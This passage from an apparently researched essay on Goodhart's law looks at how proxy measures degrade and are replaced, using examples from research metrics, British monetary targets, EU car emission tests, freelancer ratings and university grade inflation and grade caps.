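Reformers have tried to solve this by getting users to move together. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, or DORA, grew out of a meeting of cell biologists in December 2012. DORA objected above all to judging papers by their journal's impact factor, which is based on the average citations of the journal's articles, as *Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics* (2026) recounts. By the summer of 2022 almost 20,000 people and 2,600 institutions had signed it, according to Inside Higher Ed, and more than 350 organisations had just signed a newer agreement from a coalition called CoARA. CoARA commits its members to abandon "inappropriate uses" of the impact factor and the h-index.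 *COARA will not save science from the tyranny of administrative evaluation* (2024) objects that this commitment, unlike DORA, comes with no specific actions, and a signatory can presumably decide that its own uses are appropriate.

Citation measures are still common, though more so in some settings than in others. *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) analysed 532 policies for promotion to full professor from 121 countries, updated in 2023. Weighted by the number of researchers in each country, 92 per cent of the policies used some quantitative measure of research output, but 73 per cent did not mention citations. Policies covering 11 per cent of candidates warned against misusing such metrics.

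Researchers report heavier use. In Springer Nature's survey, *The state of research assessment* (2025), 55 per cent of employed researchers said their work was judged entirely or mostly by metrics, and 85 per cent of those asked about indicators named publication metrics such as citations. Both sources can be right, since promotion committees may look up citation counts that the written policy omits, and the survey also covered grants and other assessments. But people who answer a publisher's survey on this subject may not be typical. Neither source counts the h-index separately, so they don't show whether its use has fallen since the declarations.

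It is also hard to tell how much of this persistence comes from users waiting for one another. Many of the survey's respondents noted that thorough assessment takes a lot of work, and that people judging many applicants need a quick method. A committee with 300 applications might keep sorting them by h-index even if every other university had stopped.

### Whether slow abandonment is enough

An optimist can reply that degraded measures are being abandoned, if slowly. Federal regulators have removed most references to ratings. In *How are researchers currently assessed?*, 57 per cent of British respondents said that qualitative methods counted at least as much as metrics in their assessments. According to the Norwegian research-policy site fpol.no, some Danish funders have replaced one-sided metrics such as the h-index with narrative CVs, or with publication lists in which applicants explain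 why each work matters. It is particularly useful for funders to drop the h-index, because a university that drops it while its funders still use it risks losing grants.

This reply holds only if departures keep making further departures easier. If the first to leave are small institutions that nobody else depends on, the remaining users face the same incentives as before. Those who leave must also stay away, and the partial return of GPA screening since 2023, if it is real, shows that they may not. Someone must also keep comparing the measure with an outcome it does not influence, or the remaining users will have no reason to leave. Koltun and Hafner's comparison, for example, works only while award committees do not choose winners by h-index. If they started to, the correlation would recover even if the index were no better at identifying good scientists.

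Delay also does harm that later correction cannot undo. A physicist who lost a permanent post in 2015 to someone with a longer list of shared papers will not get it back when the university changes its criteria. If 5 per cent of the remaining users gave up a measure each year, about half of the original users would still rely on it after 13 years. The h-index of leading physicists lost all its correlation with awards in nine. If users left at that 5 per cent rate, the last would leave long after the first had adopted a replacement, which could by then have degraded too. John and colleagues call this cycle the proxy treadmill.

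## What happens to the replacement measure

A replacement measure can begin to lose information as soon as anything depends on it, and gaming is only one of the causes. In *The Performance Paradox* (1994), the management scholars Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta argued that performance measures run down, losing their ability to distinguish good performance from bad as they are used. Meyer later explained why in *The running down of performance measures* (2003). People generally improve their scores on whatever their organisation measures, sometimes without improving the performance it wants, and in either case the differences between their scores usually shrink.

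Van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, summarise the four processes that Meyer and Gupta hold responsible for measures losing their value. In positive learning, everyone becomes so good at the job that the measure no longer detects poor performance. In perverse learning, people find out which parts of the job count and concentrate on those, or manipulate the figures. In selection, better performers replace poor ones until only good performers remain. In suppression, people ignore real differences, as when a manager gives the whole team the same appraisal grade.

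Meyer's examples include baseball players' batting averages and emergency shutdowns at nuclear power plants. No major-league player has batted .400 over a season since 1941, and the biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this was because the general standard had risen and the gap between the best players and the rest had narrowed. A plant cannot have fewer than zero shutdowns, so once the worst plants improve, they must draw closer to the best. The figures would also converge if some plants lowered their count by hesitating to shut down a reactor when they should.

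Real improvement can make a measure much less informative. Suppose the skill of a hospital's nurses has a standard deviation of 1, and a skills test adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The test then explains 80 per cent of the variation in skill. If training brings up the weaker nurses and halves the spread of skill, while the test's error stays the same, the test explains only 50 per cent. The hospital is still better off, because its average squared error in judging a nurse falls from 0.20 to 0.125 as the nurses become more alike. If it looked only at the narrower spread of scores, it might replace a test that was working and that gave nurses a reason to train.

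A measure can also lose its value because circumstances change. Van Thiel and Leeuw report that the share of crimes solved by the Dutch police fell while the number of offenders arrested, prosecuted and punished rose. Crime had become more violent, but the measure counted minor and serious offences alike. Offenders were also acting in groups more often, so each arrest solved fewer crimes. The researchers who studied this blamed the indicator rather than the police and recommended replacing it.

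Perverse learning requires a different repair. Britain's National Health Service promised that no patient would wait more than two years for an operation, and the average recorded wait fell. But the recorded wait began only at the first hospital consultation, and hospitals had postponed consultations. Measuring the wait from an earlier point would close that gap without a new kind of measure, but a similar change would not help the Dutch police.

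### Whether the new measure tracks the same thing

To tell performers apart again, an organisation needs a measure on which they still differ. Such a measure will often correlate only weakly with the old one, because scores that have bunched together cannot predict much. A weak correlation is therefore no reason to reject a replacement, but it has two possible explanations with very different consequences.

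A weak correlation between the old and new measures may mean that the old one had become mostly noise. If the old measure correlates 0.4 with the underlying good, the new one correlates 0.7, and their errors are unrelated, the two correlate 0.28 with each other (0.4 × 0.7). In that case, the organisation has gained a better measure of the same thing.

The other explanation is that the two measures track different parts of the goal. Suppose a hospital should treat patients both quickly and kindly, and the two qualities have a correlation of 0.35. The hospital used to measure length of stay, which has a correlation of 0.9 with speed. It now measures patients' ratings, which have a correlation of 0.9 with kindness. The correlation between the two measures is again about 0.28 (0.9 × 0.35 × 0.9). This time the hospital has stopped measuring speed, and staff who respond to the new measure may treat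 patients more slowly. Because the correlation is the same in both cases, the hospital would have to compare each measure with outcomes that neither measure influences to tell the cases apart.

That comparison is rarely available for a new measure. Meyer (2002), in *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, defines a company's economic performance as the cash it will earn in the future. Nobody can measure that today, so every measure of it is indirect. A figure counts as a performance measure only if it predicted performance in the past and people can reasonably expect it to continue to. An old measure at least has a record to examine. A replacement has either no record or one from before anyone gained by raising it, and Goodhart's law is a reason to distrust that kind of record.

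A measure whose scores differ widely still needs a record of predicting later performance. Meyer gives the example of mutual funds, whose promoters advertise past returns. These returns differ a great deal between funds but have been a very poor guide to later ones. Proposals on Freelancer.com had the same weakness after AI arrived.

### The proxy treadmill

Even a replacement measure that works at first may later need replacing. John and colleagues take the term "proxy treadmill" from the biologists Dakota McCoy and David Haig, who used it for a contest between embryos and their mothers. Early in pregnancy, a mother's body once relied on luteinizing hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved a hormone that mimics it, which improved their chances of survival. Mothers came to require more of the mimic hormone, embryos produced more, and mutations made it last longer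 in the blood. Human embryos now make enormous quantities of it.

According to John and colleagues, a treadmill has three features. It is unstable, because the people being judged keep finding new ways to raise the proxy. It escalates, as when universities expect ever more publications from job applicants. It also becomes more elaborate, as when colleges respond to inflated grades by considering extracurricular activities too. Each addition costs money and gives people something new to game. Van Thiel and Leeuw note that the growth of performance measurement in government greatly increased the number of auditors and regulators.

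Inflation does not always destroy a proxy's value, however. John and colleagues distinguish proxies that collapse from ones that inflate and then settle at a less informative level. Others stay informative while they inflate because good performers can raise them more easily than bad ones, as with schooling in Spence's model. A few, such as the height of the bar a high jumper clears, can rise only if the performance they measure improves.

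The underlying good can improve even on a treadmill where measures are repeatedly gamed and replaced. John and colleagues cite the regulation of medicines. Drug companies spent the twentieth century finding ways around the rules, and governments kept changing them, yet medicines became far safer than they were when people sold arsenic as a universal cure. So the need for repeated repairs does not show that the repairs fail. Judging them requires following particular replacements over time to see how much of each improvement survives until the next one.

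### From money targets to an inflation target

British monetary policy is probably the optimist's strongest example. Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he stated his law, and he was thinking about control of the money supply. In the 1970s British governments began to treat growth in the money supply as a guide to future inflation, and from 1976 they published targets for it. The main target was for sterling M3, which consisted of cash and sterling bank deposits.

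The authorities tried to restrain sterling M3 with a scheme known as the corset, which penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks got round this by guaranteeing companies' short-term debts, which investors then bought directly. The companies still got their credit, but it no longer appeared in the banks' deposits. After the government abolished the corset in 1980, much of this lending returned to the banks and sterling M3 jumped. It grew by nearly 20 per cent in 1980–81, against a target of 7 to 11 per cent. Britain was in a deep recession, and inflation fell from 18 per cent in 1980 to below 5 per cent in 1983, even though policy looked loose when judged by sterling M3.

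Governments then followed much of the treadmill pattern. They raised the target range, added other definitions of money, and gave up on sterling M3 in the mid-1980s. Next they turned to the exchange rate, and in October 1990 Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which tied the pound to other European currencies. Speculators forced the pound out in September 1992. The following month the government announced an inflation target of 1 to 4 per cent. It chose a price index that excluded mortgage interest, because otherwise raising interest rates to reduce inflation would at first have raised the index.

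The new target worked well for 15 years. In 1997 the government set it at 2.5 per cent and gave the Bank control of interest rates. If inflation was more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Bank's governor had to write a public letter explaining why. No governor had to do so until April 2007, after the government had switched to a different index and a target of 2 per cent.

The record since then is worse. Inflation passed 5 per cent in both 2008 and 2011, fell to about zero in 2015 and reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022. It returned to 2 per cent in May 2024 but was back at 3.8 per cent by the summer of 2025. The Bank repeatedly missed its target, but the index still measured inflation accurately. In 2022 it rose steeply because prices did, and everyone could see that the Bank was missing its goal, whereas people had been misled about the state of policy by sterling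 M3.

The inflation target did not cover risks to the financial system. Between the mid-1990s and 2007, average house prices roughly tripled and banks took on far more debt, while inflation stayed close to target. Inflation varied so little in those years that it was a poor guide to how well policy was working, which resembles Meyer and Gupta's positive learning. Stable prices were close to all that people wanted from monetary policy, but the 2008 crisis came from financial risks, for which nobody had set a target. Parliament later gave a separate committee at the Bank the job of watching for those risks, which have no single measure comparable to the inflation rate.

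### A new emissions test for cars

In European car testing, the replacement measure was better than the old one but then began to drift. Since 2009 the European Union has limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sells. The limits apply to official values from a laboratory test. A petrol or diesel car's emissions per kilometre follow directly from its fuel use, so drivers can check the official value against the fuel they buy.

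Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, compare official and on-road emissions for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. They use fuel logs that German drivers post voluntarily on the website Spritmonitor.de and, for cars registered from 2021, readings from meters that the EU requires in new cars. The gap is the percentage by which emissions on the road exceed the official value. These figures leave out plug-in hybrids:

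| Year of registration | Test | Gap in drivers' logs | Gap from on-board meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 4% | |
| 2016 | Old | 37% | |
| 2018 | Old | 30% | |
| 2018 | New | 8% | |
| 2021 | New | about 11% | 17.7% |
| 2022 | New | 11–12% | 18.3% |
| 2023 | New | 12% | 19.2% |
| 2024 | New | little changed | |

The EU began replacing the old test in September 2017 with one that, according to the European Commission, better represents real driving. For cars registered in 2018, the gap was 30 per cent by the old test and 8 per cent by the new one. ICCT (2019) warned that the new test would not close the gap on its own, and in the drivers' logs the gap grew by about half between 2018 and 2023. An earlier ICCT edition put it at 14 per cent for 2022. The figure in the table is lower, but Díaz and colleagues changed some of the calculations, so the difference doesn't mean that the gap shrank.

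The meters show a larger gap than drivers' logs do, probably because the drivers who keep logs mostly own their cars. About 60 per cent of new cars in Europe are registered to companies, and earlier ICCT work found that the gap was about eight points larger for company cars. The figure for 2023 is the least certain because it covers only 13 per cent of registrations. The method used by the Commission's researchers gives a gap of between 22 and 23 per cent for that year.

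Even so, the gap is widening more slowly under the new test. It widened by an average of 2.2 points a year under the old test between 2001 and 2016, and by about 0.8 points a year under the new one, in both the logs and the meters. Díaz and colleagues do not establish why it is widening for ordinary cars. Manufacturers may be learning to do well in the test, or people may be driving differently.

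As with grades from different colleges, differences between makes mislead buyers more than the overall gap does. The average gap for 2021 to 2023 was 9 per cent for Toyota and 26 per cent for Renault and Fiat. A typical Toyota with an official value of 120 grams per kilometre would therefore emit about 131 grams, and a typical Renault with the same official value would emit about 151.

The official values have become nearly useless as estimates for plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery that owners can charge or on a petrol or diesel engine. Their average gap was 265 per cent for cars registered in 2021, 323 per cent for 2022 and 401 per cent for 2023, so the latest cars emit about five times their official value. Most of this gap comes from the utility factor, which is the share of driving that the rules assume is electric. The rules assume this share, which rises with the car's electric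 range, because laboratory tests can measure emissions with a full battery and an empty one but not how often the owner will plug the car in.

A hypothetical example shows how sensitive the result is to the assumed share of electric driving. Suppose a hybrid emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and none on its battery. If the rules assume that 80 per cent of driving is electric, the official value is 30 grams. If the true share is 25 per cent, the car emits 112.5 grams, which is 275 per cent above the official value. Suppose the manufacturer then fits a larger battery, and the assumed share rises to 85 per cent. The official value drops to 22.5 grams. If owners charge no more than before, the car still emits 112.5 grams, which is now 400 per cent above the official value.

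According to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026), regulators adjusted the formula in 2025 to correct the assumption and plan another correction for 2027, but a preliminary draft in the European Parliament proposes suspending future corrections. The ICCT's European director told the site that the estimates are still inaccurate after the 2025 change.

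Since the better test was introduced, emissions on the road have fallen less than official values. Official values for new cars fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by 15 per cent, thanks to the growing share of electric cars. Without zero-emission cars, the falls were 16 per cent and 1 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is probably too low, because the estimate uses drivers' logs for ordinary cars up to 2020 and the meters from 2021, and the meters show a gap between official and on-road emissions that is five to seven points larger. Correcting for this would still leave the fall on the road well short of 16 per cent. ICCT (2024), which used drivers' logs throughout, found that official emissions of combustion and hybrid cars fell by 19.5 per cent between 2009 and 2022, while their emissions on the road fell by 5.8 per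 cent.

### Private ratings that became public

In online marketplaces, the people who give ratings are often the ones who inflate them. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labour market where employers rate freelancers from one to five stars after each job. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33 to 85 per cent. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which they obtained data, and the version published in 2022 reports the same pattern.

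About two-thirds of the rise in freelancers' star ratings was inflation rather than better work. Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict star ratings from the written comments that employers left in the early years, then applied it to later comments. Actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86 over the period they compared, but the ratings predicted from comments rose only to 4.25. Inflation probably accounts for more than this gap, since employers may have become more generous in their comments as well. Employers who described work as "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

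To get more candid answers, the platform added a private question and promised not to show the answers to freelancers or other employers. At first it asked employers whether they would hire the freelancer again, and from June 2014 it asked how likely they were to recommend the freelancer, on a scale from 0 to 10. About 15 per cent of employers answered the first version with "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4 per cent gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28 per cent had publicly given more than four stars. Employers almost never gave a poor public rating and a favourable private answer. Over the following months, private scores fell while public ratings for the same jobs continued to rise.

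In March 2015 the platform began showing freelancers' average private scores on their profiles, where future employers could see them. It updated each average only after five new scores, so that freelancers could not work out who had given each score. The replacement measure immediately began to inflate, as the public ratings had. Private scores rose, while the comments written about the same jobs hardly changed.

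The inflation was small at first. Private scores rose relative to what the comments implied, by an average of 0.13 points on the 10-point scale, or about 8 per cent of a standard deviation. In the estimate that allows for a trend, they rose by 0.07 points immediately and then by 0.01 points a month, or about 0.2 points after a year. These results are clearer evidence of inflation than of a collapse, though the public ratings had also taken years to reach their ceiling.

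Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, since freelancers could not identify who had marked them down. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers did not want to harm someone's chances of finding work. They also allow that freelancers may have told employers how much the private scores now mattered. In both cases, employers inflate ratings because the ratings have consequences, and those same consequences make the ratings worth collecting.

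Suppose, in their model, that half of freelancers are good and do satisfactory work 80 per cent of the time, while the others do so 20 per cent of the time. If employers honestly rate each job as satisfactory or not, a single rating explains 36 per cent of the variation in freelancer quality. Now suppose each employer counts some fraction of the income a freelancer loses from a bad rating as their own loss, with the fractions spread evenly from zero to one across employers, and values honesty at a tenth of what a satisfactory job is worth. In equilibrium, only 43 per cent of dissatisfied employers rate honestly. The share of good ratings rises from 50 to 78 per cent, and a single rating explains just 10 per cent of the variation in quality.

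As in the models of trust, inflation stops there because a good rating has come to mean less, so freelancers lose less by not getting one. The pressure may last longer with five stars than with two grades. As five stars become normal, four stars start to look like a warning rather than praise, so an employer who would once have given four now has a reason to give five.

Inflated ratings can still be informative, though only about people who have a long record. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) uses a model, a survey and eBay data to estimate that buyers can identify a seller's type more than 95 per cent of the time after 25 transactions, even though the ratings are biased. The result is similar in the worked example, where one inflated rating identifies a freelancer's type correctly 63 per cent of the time and 25 ratings do so about 95 per cent of the time. More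 ratings help because bad ratings are still honest and weak freelancers collect more of them.

### What kept some replacements informative

The three replacements differ in several ways at once:

| | Inflation target | New car test | Private feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness to the good | Records consumer prices directly, but not financial stability | Estimates road emissions in a laboratory and assumes how often owners charge hybrids | Asks employers for their opinion of the work |
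| Who does the measuring | The national statistics office | Testing bodies, in tests that carmakers arrange and pay for | Employers, many of whom do not want to harm the freelancer |
| Independent check | Other price indices and data | Drivers' logs, and on-board meters since 2021 | Written comments, which can inflate too |
| Later record | Still reports prices, though policy has missed the target badly | Gap much smaller than before but widening, and very large for plug-in hybrids | Began to inflate once published |

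Comparing three cases cannot show which of these differences matters most. The inflation target had nearly every advantage, so its record does not show which one protected it. Inflation also fell during the 1990s in countries without such a target, so the target can't fully explain those calm years. Comparisons within a single case are more reliable because fewer things change at once.

The best evidence concerns the consequences attached to a measure. When the labour market published its private scores, the scores rose but the comments did not become more positive, even though the same kind of people were answering the same question. The main change was that a low score would now do a freelancer more harm. The scores inflated even though an employer's opinion is about as close to the quality of the work as a measure can get.

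In car testing, a measure's closeness to what it stands for seems to matter. Ordinary cars and plug-in hybrids go through the same test, often for the same manufacturers, but in 2023 the gap between official and real-world values was 19 per cent for ordinary cars and 401 per cent for hybrids. An ordinary car's official value rests mostly on measured fuel use, while a hybrid's depends heavily on an assumption about how often its owner charges it. The manufacturer can improve a hybrid's official value by changing the battery, even if the owner never charges it.

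Argentina provides some evidence that it matters who does the measuring. In 2007 its government took control of the statistics office's work on prices, and for several years afterwards official inflation was around 10 per cent while private economists' estimates were above 20. A price index can therefore drift even when it is close to the good it stands for. Neither the Bank nor the ministers who set the target calculated the British index, which was an advantage. But separation helps only if the person measuring has no stake in the result. Employers on the labour market were separate from the freelancers they judged, yet they still had a reason to prefer a good result.

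An independent check reveals drift but doesn't by itself stop it. Drivers' logs showed the old car test's gap growing for years before regulators replaced the test. John and colleagues quote the business writers Colin Bryar and Bill Carr, who advise companies to assume that any metric will drift unless they regularly validate it by independent means. EU law now requires such a check. According to the European Environment Agency, the Commission must monitor the on-board meters to make sure that official values stay representative.

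The EU may soon attach consequences to the meters' readings as well. The Commission has to assess by the end of 2026 whether it can use them to adjust how it judges each manufacturer's emissions from 2030. Díaz and colleagues want this adjustment to start as early as 2027. It would bring the rules closer to what cars emit on the road, but it would also give carmakers a stake in the readings, which have so far carried no reward. Because carmakers would have that stake, and have collected the data published to date, the meters would need a separate check. The best one available might be the records of drivers who still write down how much fuel they buy.

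## Whether learning recovers when employers look elsewhere

Grades help employers identify able graduates and give students a reason to study. An employer that stops screening by GPA and hires its own former interns may get better recruits. But it also removes part of the reward for good grades, and students may put the effort they save into getting internships rather than into learning.

The economist Robert Schwager has modelled employers who, as the optimist expects, use other signals once inflation has made grades too weak. *Assessments in Education* (2022) mentions his model in a review of research on assessment. Other signals can inform employers about applicants, but employers have little reason to consider how their choice of signal affects studying. One employer's decision hardly changes how hard students work, and most of the students it does affect will work for somebody else.

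### Productive effort

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) analyses when a measure can direct people's effort to where an evaluator wants it. In their model, a person divides a limited amount of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only the results of these activities, such as test scores and homework marks, and combines them into one overall score. Gaming uses up effort that could go to productive activities, which raise both the proxy and the underlying good.

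Their example is a teacher who marks a test and homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying answers from the internet adds 3 points to the homework. Cheating and copying each raise one mark faster than study does, but replacing an hour of study takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in all. The teacher can therefore make study the best choice by giving the two marks fairly similar weights. If each extra hour earns as much as the last, any weight on the test between one third and two thirds works. With 80 per cent on the test, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points to the final grade, compared with 2 for an hour of study.

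If cheating and copying earned 5 points an hour, 48 minutes would replace an hour of study, and no weights would make students study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this test works in general. If a mix of other activities can match an hour of study on every mark in less than an hour, no scheme that rewards higher marks will make people study. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the marks is enough to make them study. Diminishing returns affect which weights work, but not whether such weights exist.

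This is a problem for the optimistic argument. A teacher who notices the cheating might drop the test and rely on homework alone, and then every student would copy the homework. Both measures were easy to game, but together they rewarded studying because it raised scores on both.

### How a student divides 30 hours

The same reasoning applies to a student whose prospective employers are giving less weight to grades and more to internships. Suppose she has 30 hours a week left after doing enough to pass. She can spend them studying, finding and taking leniently graded courses, or getting and doing internships. An hour of study adds 2 points to her grade record, and an hour on lenient courses adds 3. An hour on internships adds 3 points to her internship record. An hour of study also adds 1.5 points to that record if companies choose interns for their knowledge, but nothing if they choose them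 through contacts.

Employers judge her by a weighted average of the two records. Both have diminishing returns, so the calculation uses the square root of the points in each. She divides her time to make the average as high as possible, which gives these weekly hours of study:

| Weight on grades | Lenient courses exist, internships reward learning | Lenient courses exist, internships go by contacts | No lenient courses, internships reward learning | No lenient courses, internships go by contacts |
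|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 80% | 8 | 0 | 30 | 27 |
| 50% | 30 | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| 20% | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column of results, the student's study time rises from nothing to 30 hours when employers move from grades alone to an even mixture. It falls back to nothing if they then abandon grades completely. She studies full time only when grades have between 46 and 63 per cent of the weight.

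The reason is easiest to see without diminishing returns. If w is the weight on grades, an hour of study earns 2w + 1.5(1 − w), an hour on lenient courses earns 3w, and an hour on internships earns 3(1 − w). When employers lower w by 0.1, study loses 0.05, lenient courses lose 0.3 and internships gain 0.3. Study becomes more attractive relative to lenient courses but less so relative to internships. Changing the measure therefore raises learning if students' alternative to studying is gaming the old measure, and lowers it if their alternative is working on the new one.

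The change does not affect study in the second column. When internships go by contacts, study only improves grades, and 40 minutes spent on lenient courses improves them as much as an hour of study. The student therefore moves her time from one kind of gaming to another. A change also does not affect students who study for other reasons, such as curiosity or a professional exam.

The last two columns show that when a college removes lenient courses, study increases only if employers still give grades enough weight. When employers look only at grades, removing these courses raises study from zero to 30 hours. When grades have 20 per cent of the weight and internships reward learning, removing them has no effect, because the student has already stopped taking them.

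The real shift has probably been smaller than the table's extremes, since NACE's surveys show that employers with and without a GPA filter consider nearly the same other things, and graduate schools still look at grades. Time spent on internships isn't necessarily wasted either, because an intern may learn things a course would not have taught. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* also assumes that people know exactly what earns a high score. A later paper, *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), allows for people who don't fully understand the rule, which seems closer to the situation of a student guessing what recruiters want.

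Some replacements, like the aptitude test in the earlier classroom example, give students no reason to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan therefore warn against looking for a measure that people cannot influence at all. Employers who recruit from a short list of colleges use something close to such a measure, because studying after admission does not change which college a student attends.

### Easier grades and less study

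The model assumes that students respond to what grades reward. The economist Philip Babcock tested this in *Real Costs of Nominal Grade Inflation?* (2010), using course evaluations from 12 quarters at the University of California, San Diego, in which students reported how long they studied and what grade they expected. He compared classes in the same course taught by the same instructor, and estimated that average study time would be about 50 per cent lower in classes where the average expected grade was an A than in those where it was a C.

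The estimate comes from students' own reports, and few classes differ by as much as two whole grades. Some of the link could also arise because a class that happens to find the material easy would expect better grades and study less. But study time depended mainly on classmates' expected grades rather than the student's own, which suggests that students were responding to the standard in the class.

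Babcock measured hours rather than learning. In *Easy A's, Less Pay*, Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) followed high school students in Los Angeles from 2004 to 2013 and in Maryland from 2013 to 2023. The Los Angeles sample has 868,217 students, and the Maryland records also cover college and earnings. For each maths and English teacher, they estimated mean grade inflation, or how far grades exceeded what the students' test scores, earlier grades and other records would predict. They also estimated passing grade inflation, or how readily a teacher passes students who would otherwise fail.

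To estimate a teacher's leniency in one year, they used the same teacher's grading in other years, so that an unusually good class would not make its teacher look lenient. They also held constant how good teachers were at raising test scores and at improving things like attendance. The table gives the effect of a year with maths and English teachers who are one standard deviation more lenient:

| Outcome | Higher grades on average | Readier to pass students |
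|---|---|---|
| Next year's maths score, Los Angeles | −0.024 standard deviations | No effect |
| Next year's English score, Los Angeles | −0.021 standard deviations | No effect |
| Finishing high school within five years, Los Angeles | −0.8 percentage points | +0.5 points |
| Finishing high school within five years, Maryland | −0.1 points | +0.2 points |
| Enrolling in any college the next year, Maryland | −0.6 points | No effect |
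| Annual earnings one to six years later, Maryland | $56 to $145 lower | Slightly higher in the first three years |

The loss in maths is about a fifth of the gain from having a teacher who is one standard deviation better at raising test scores, and the loss in English is a little over a third of that gain. Average leniency lowered later scores for both stronger and weaker students.

Letting more students pass, by contrast, made them less likely to repeat a year and more likely to graduate, especially if they had been weak students before high school. It also increased enrolment in two-year colleges but reduced enrolment in four-year ones. "Lenient grading" is therefore too broad a term for what harms learning, because students near the pass mark may gain from staying in school, while higher grades throughout the class give everyone less reason to work.

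Denning and colleagues calculate that one teacher's extra leniency costs a year's 92 students a total of $213,872 in lifetime earnings, or about $2,300 each. This assumes that the percentage loss seen in the first six years continues throughout their careers, which nobody has observed.

Nobody assigned these students to teachers at random, so lenient teachers may differ from others in ways the data don't show. It is reassuring that the students' records from two years earlier, which the estimates had not used, hardly predicted who got a lenient teacher. Denning and colleagues also cite research from the US Naval Academy, which assigns instructors at random. It found that students whose instructors gave higher grades tended to do worse in follow-on courses. After a reform made high grades easier to get across North Carolina, researchers found lower attendance, and lower ACT scores for some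 students.

### When employers cannot see grades

In all these studies, the difficulty of earning a good grade changes while employers' use of grades stays the same. To find out what happens when employers look elsewhere, researchers would need to change how much grades matter to employers and leave the grading standard alone. Some leading American business schools have come close to this, because their students follow a rule of not telling employers their grades, so recruiters have to judge them in other ways.

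The economists Eric Floyd, Sorabh Tomar and Daniel Lee compared students under rules that hide grades from employers with similar students elsewhere. They estimated that hiding grades reduced academic effort within courses by about 5 per cent. Students took part in more extracurricular activities, as one would expect if they moved their effort to things employers could still see. But they also chose harder courses.

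Both of the student's alternatives in the worked example appear here. Hiding grades made lenient courses less attractive and activities outside the classroom more attractive. It is uncertain whether these students learned less, because slightly less effort in a harder course could teach more. Employers also know much more about business students than about most new graduates, because business students already have one degree and often years of work experience. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that effort simply returns to learning when users abandon a measure.

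### Publishing each course's median

A college can instead try to repair the grade and keep people using it. In the late 1990s, Cornell University decided to print each course's median grade on transcripts, so that readers could see whether an A was rare or routine. It hoped this would encourage students to take courses with low medians. It began posting the medians online in 1998 but added them to transcripts only a decade later, and only for new students.

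For those ten years, students planning their courses could easily look up which ones were graded leniently, while an employer reading a transcript saw only the grades. Talia Bar, Vrinda Kadiyali and Asaf Zussman found in *Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (2009) that students moved toward leniently graded courses after the medians went online, although more able students did so less. This shift added to grade inflation across the university.

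Cornell gave the median grades to students, who could use them to find easy courses, before it gave them to employers, who relied on the grades. If transcripts had included the medians from the start, employers could have discounted an easy A, and students would have gained less by looking for one. The university stopped posting the medians publicly in 2011 but kept them on transcripts. Its experience is therefore stronger evidence against showing medians to students before employers than against publishing them at all.

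### Limits at Wellesley and Princeton

Wellesley College and Princeton both limited high grades in 2004. Wellesley capped the average grade in most introductory and intermediate courses at a B+. Kristin Butcher, Patrick McEwan and Akila Weerapana compared departments that had to lower their grades, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, with economics and the sciences, where grades were already low enough.

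Professors complied, and grades at the top of the scale spread out again. In the affected departments, enrolments and the number of majors fell, students gave professors worse ratings, and racial gaps in grades widened. The loss of students suggests that generous grades had attracted some of them, but it does not show whether those who stayed learned more. Professors who want good ratings and full classes have little reason to support such a policy, and Wellesley has since dropped it.

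Princeton set each department a target of 35 per cent for grades in the A range, including A-minuses. A faculty committee reviewed the policy ten years later and noted that much of the fall in grades had come before the policy took effect, while the university was still debating it. Princeton then gave up the targets. According to Reason's *60% of Harvard Grades Were A's in 2025* (2026), 66.7 per cent of grades at Princeton were in the A range in 2024–25, so any restraint the policy achieved did not last after it ended.

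### Harvard's cap

Harvard's October 2025 report on grading argued that the college's grades were failing in their main purposes and damaging its academic culture. According to Reason, the report said professors were under pressure to grade leniently because they did not want to seem more demanding than their colleagues, students disputed grades more, and the college expected them to support students under stress. Many courses had also replaced big exams with small assignments that make it hard to tell students apart. None of these pressures eases when employers stop asking for a GPA, so that change alone gives professors little reason to return to stricter grading.

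In May 2026 Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A's in each course to 20 per cent of students plus four. The limit does not apply to A-minuses. CBS News' *Harvard faculty votes to limit number of A's awarded* reports that the faculty rejected a proposal to let courses opt out, and will review the policy after three years. The faculty also voted 498 to 157 to award internal prizes by students' average percentile rank in their courses instead of GPA, according to College News' *Harvard Faculty Votes to Cap A's, Tackles Grade Inflation Crisis*. These ranks will not appear on transcripts.

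The additional four A's matter a lot in small courses. In a course of 100 students, 24 can get an A, but in a course of ten, six can, and in a course of five, everyone can. *An Improved Grade Cap Amendment* (2026), a proposal to change the formula, predicted fierce competition in large classes and none in small ones. It warned that students might choose small courses that don't interest them, or advanced ones they aren't ready for, to get better grades.

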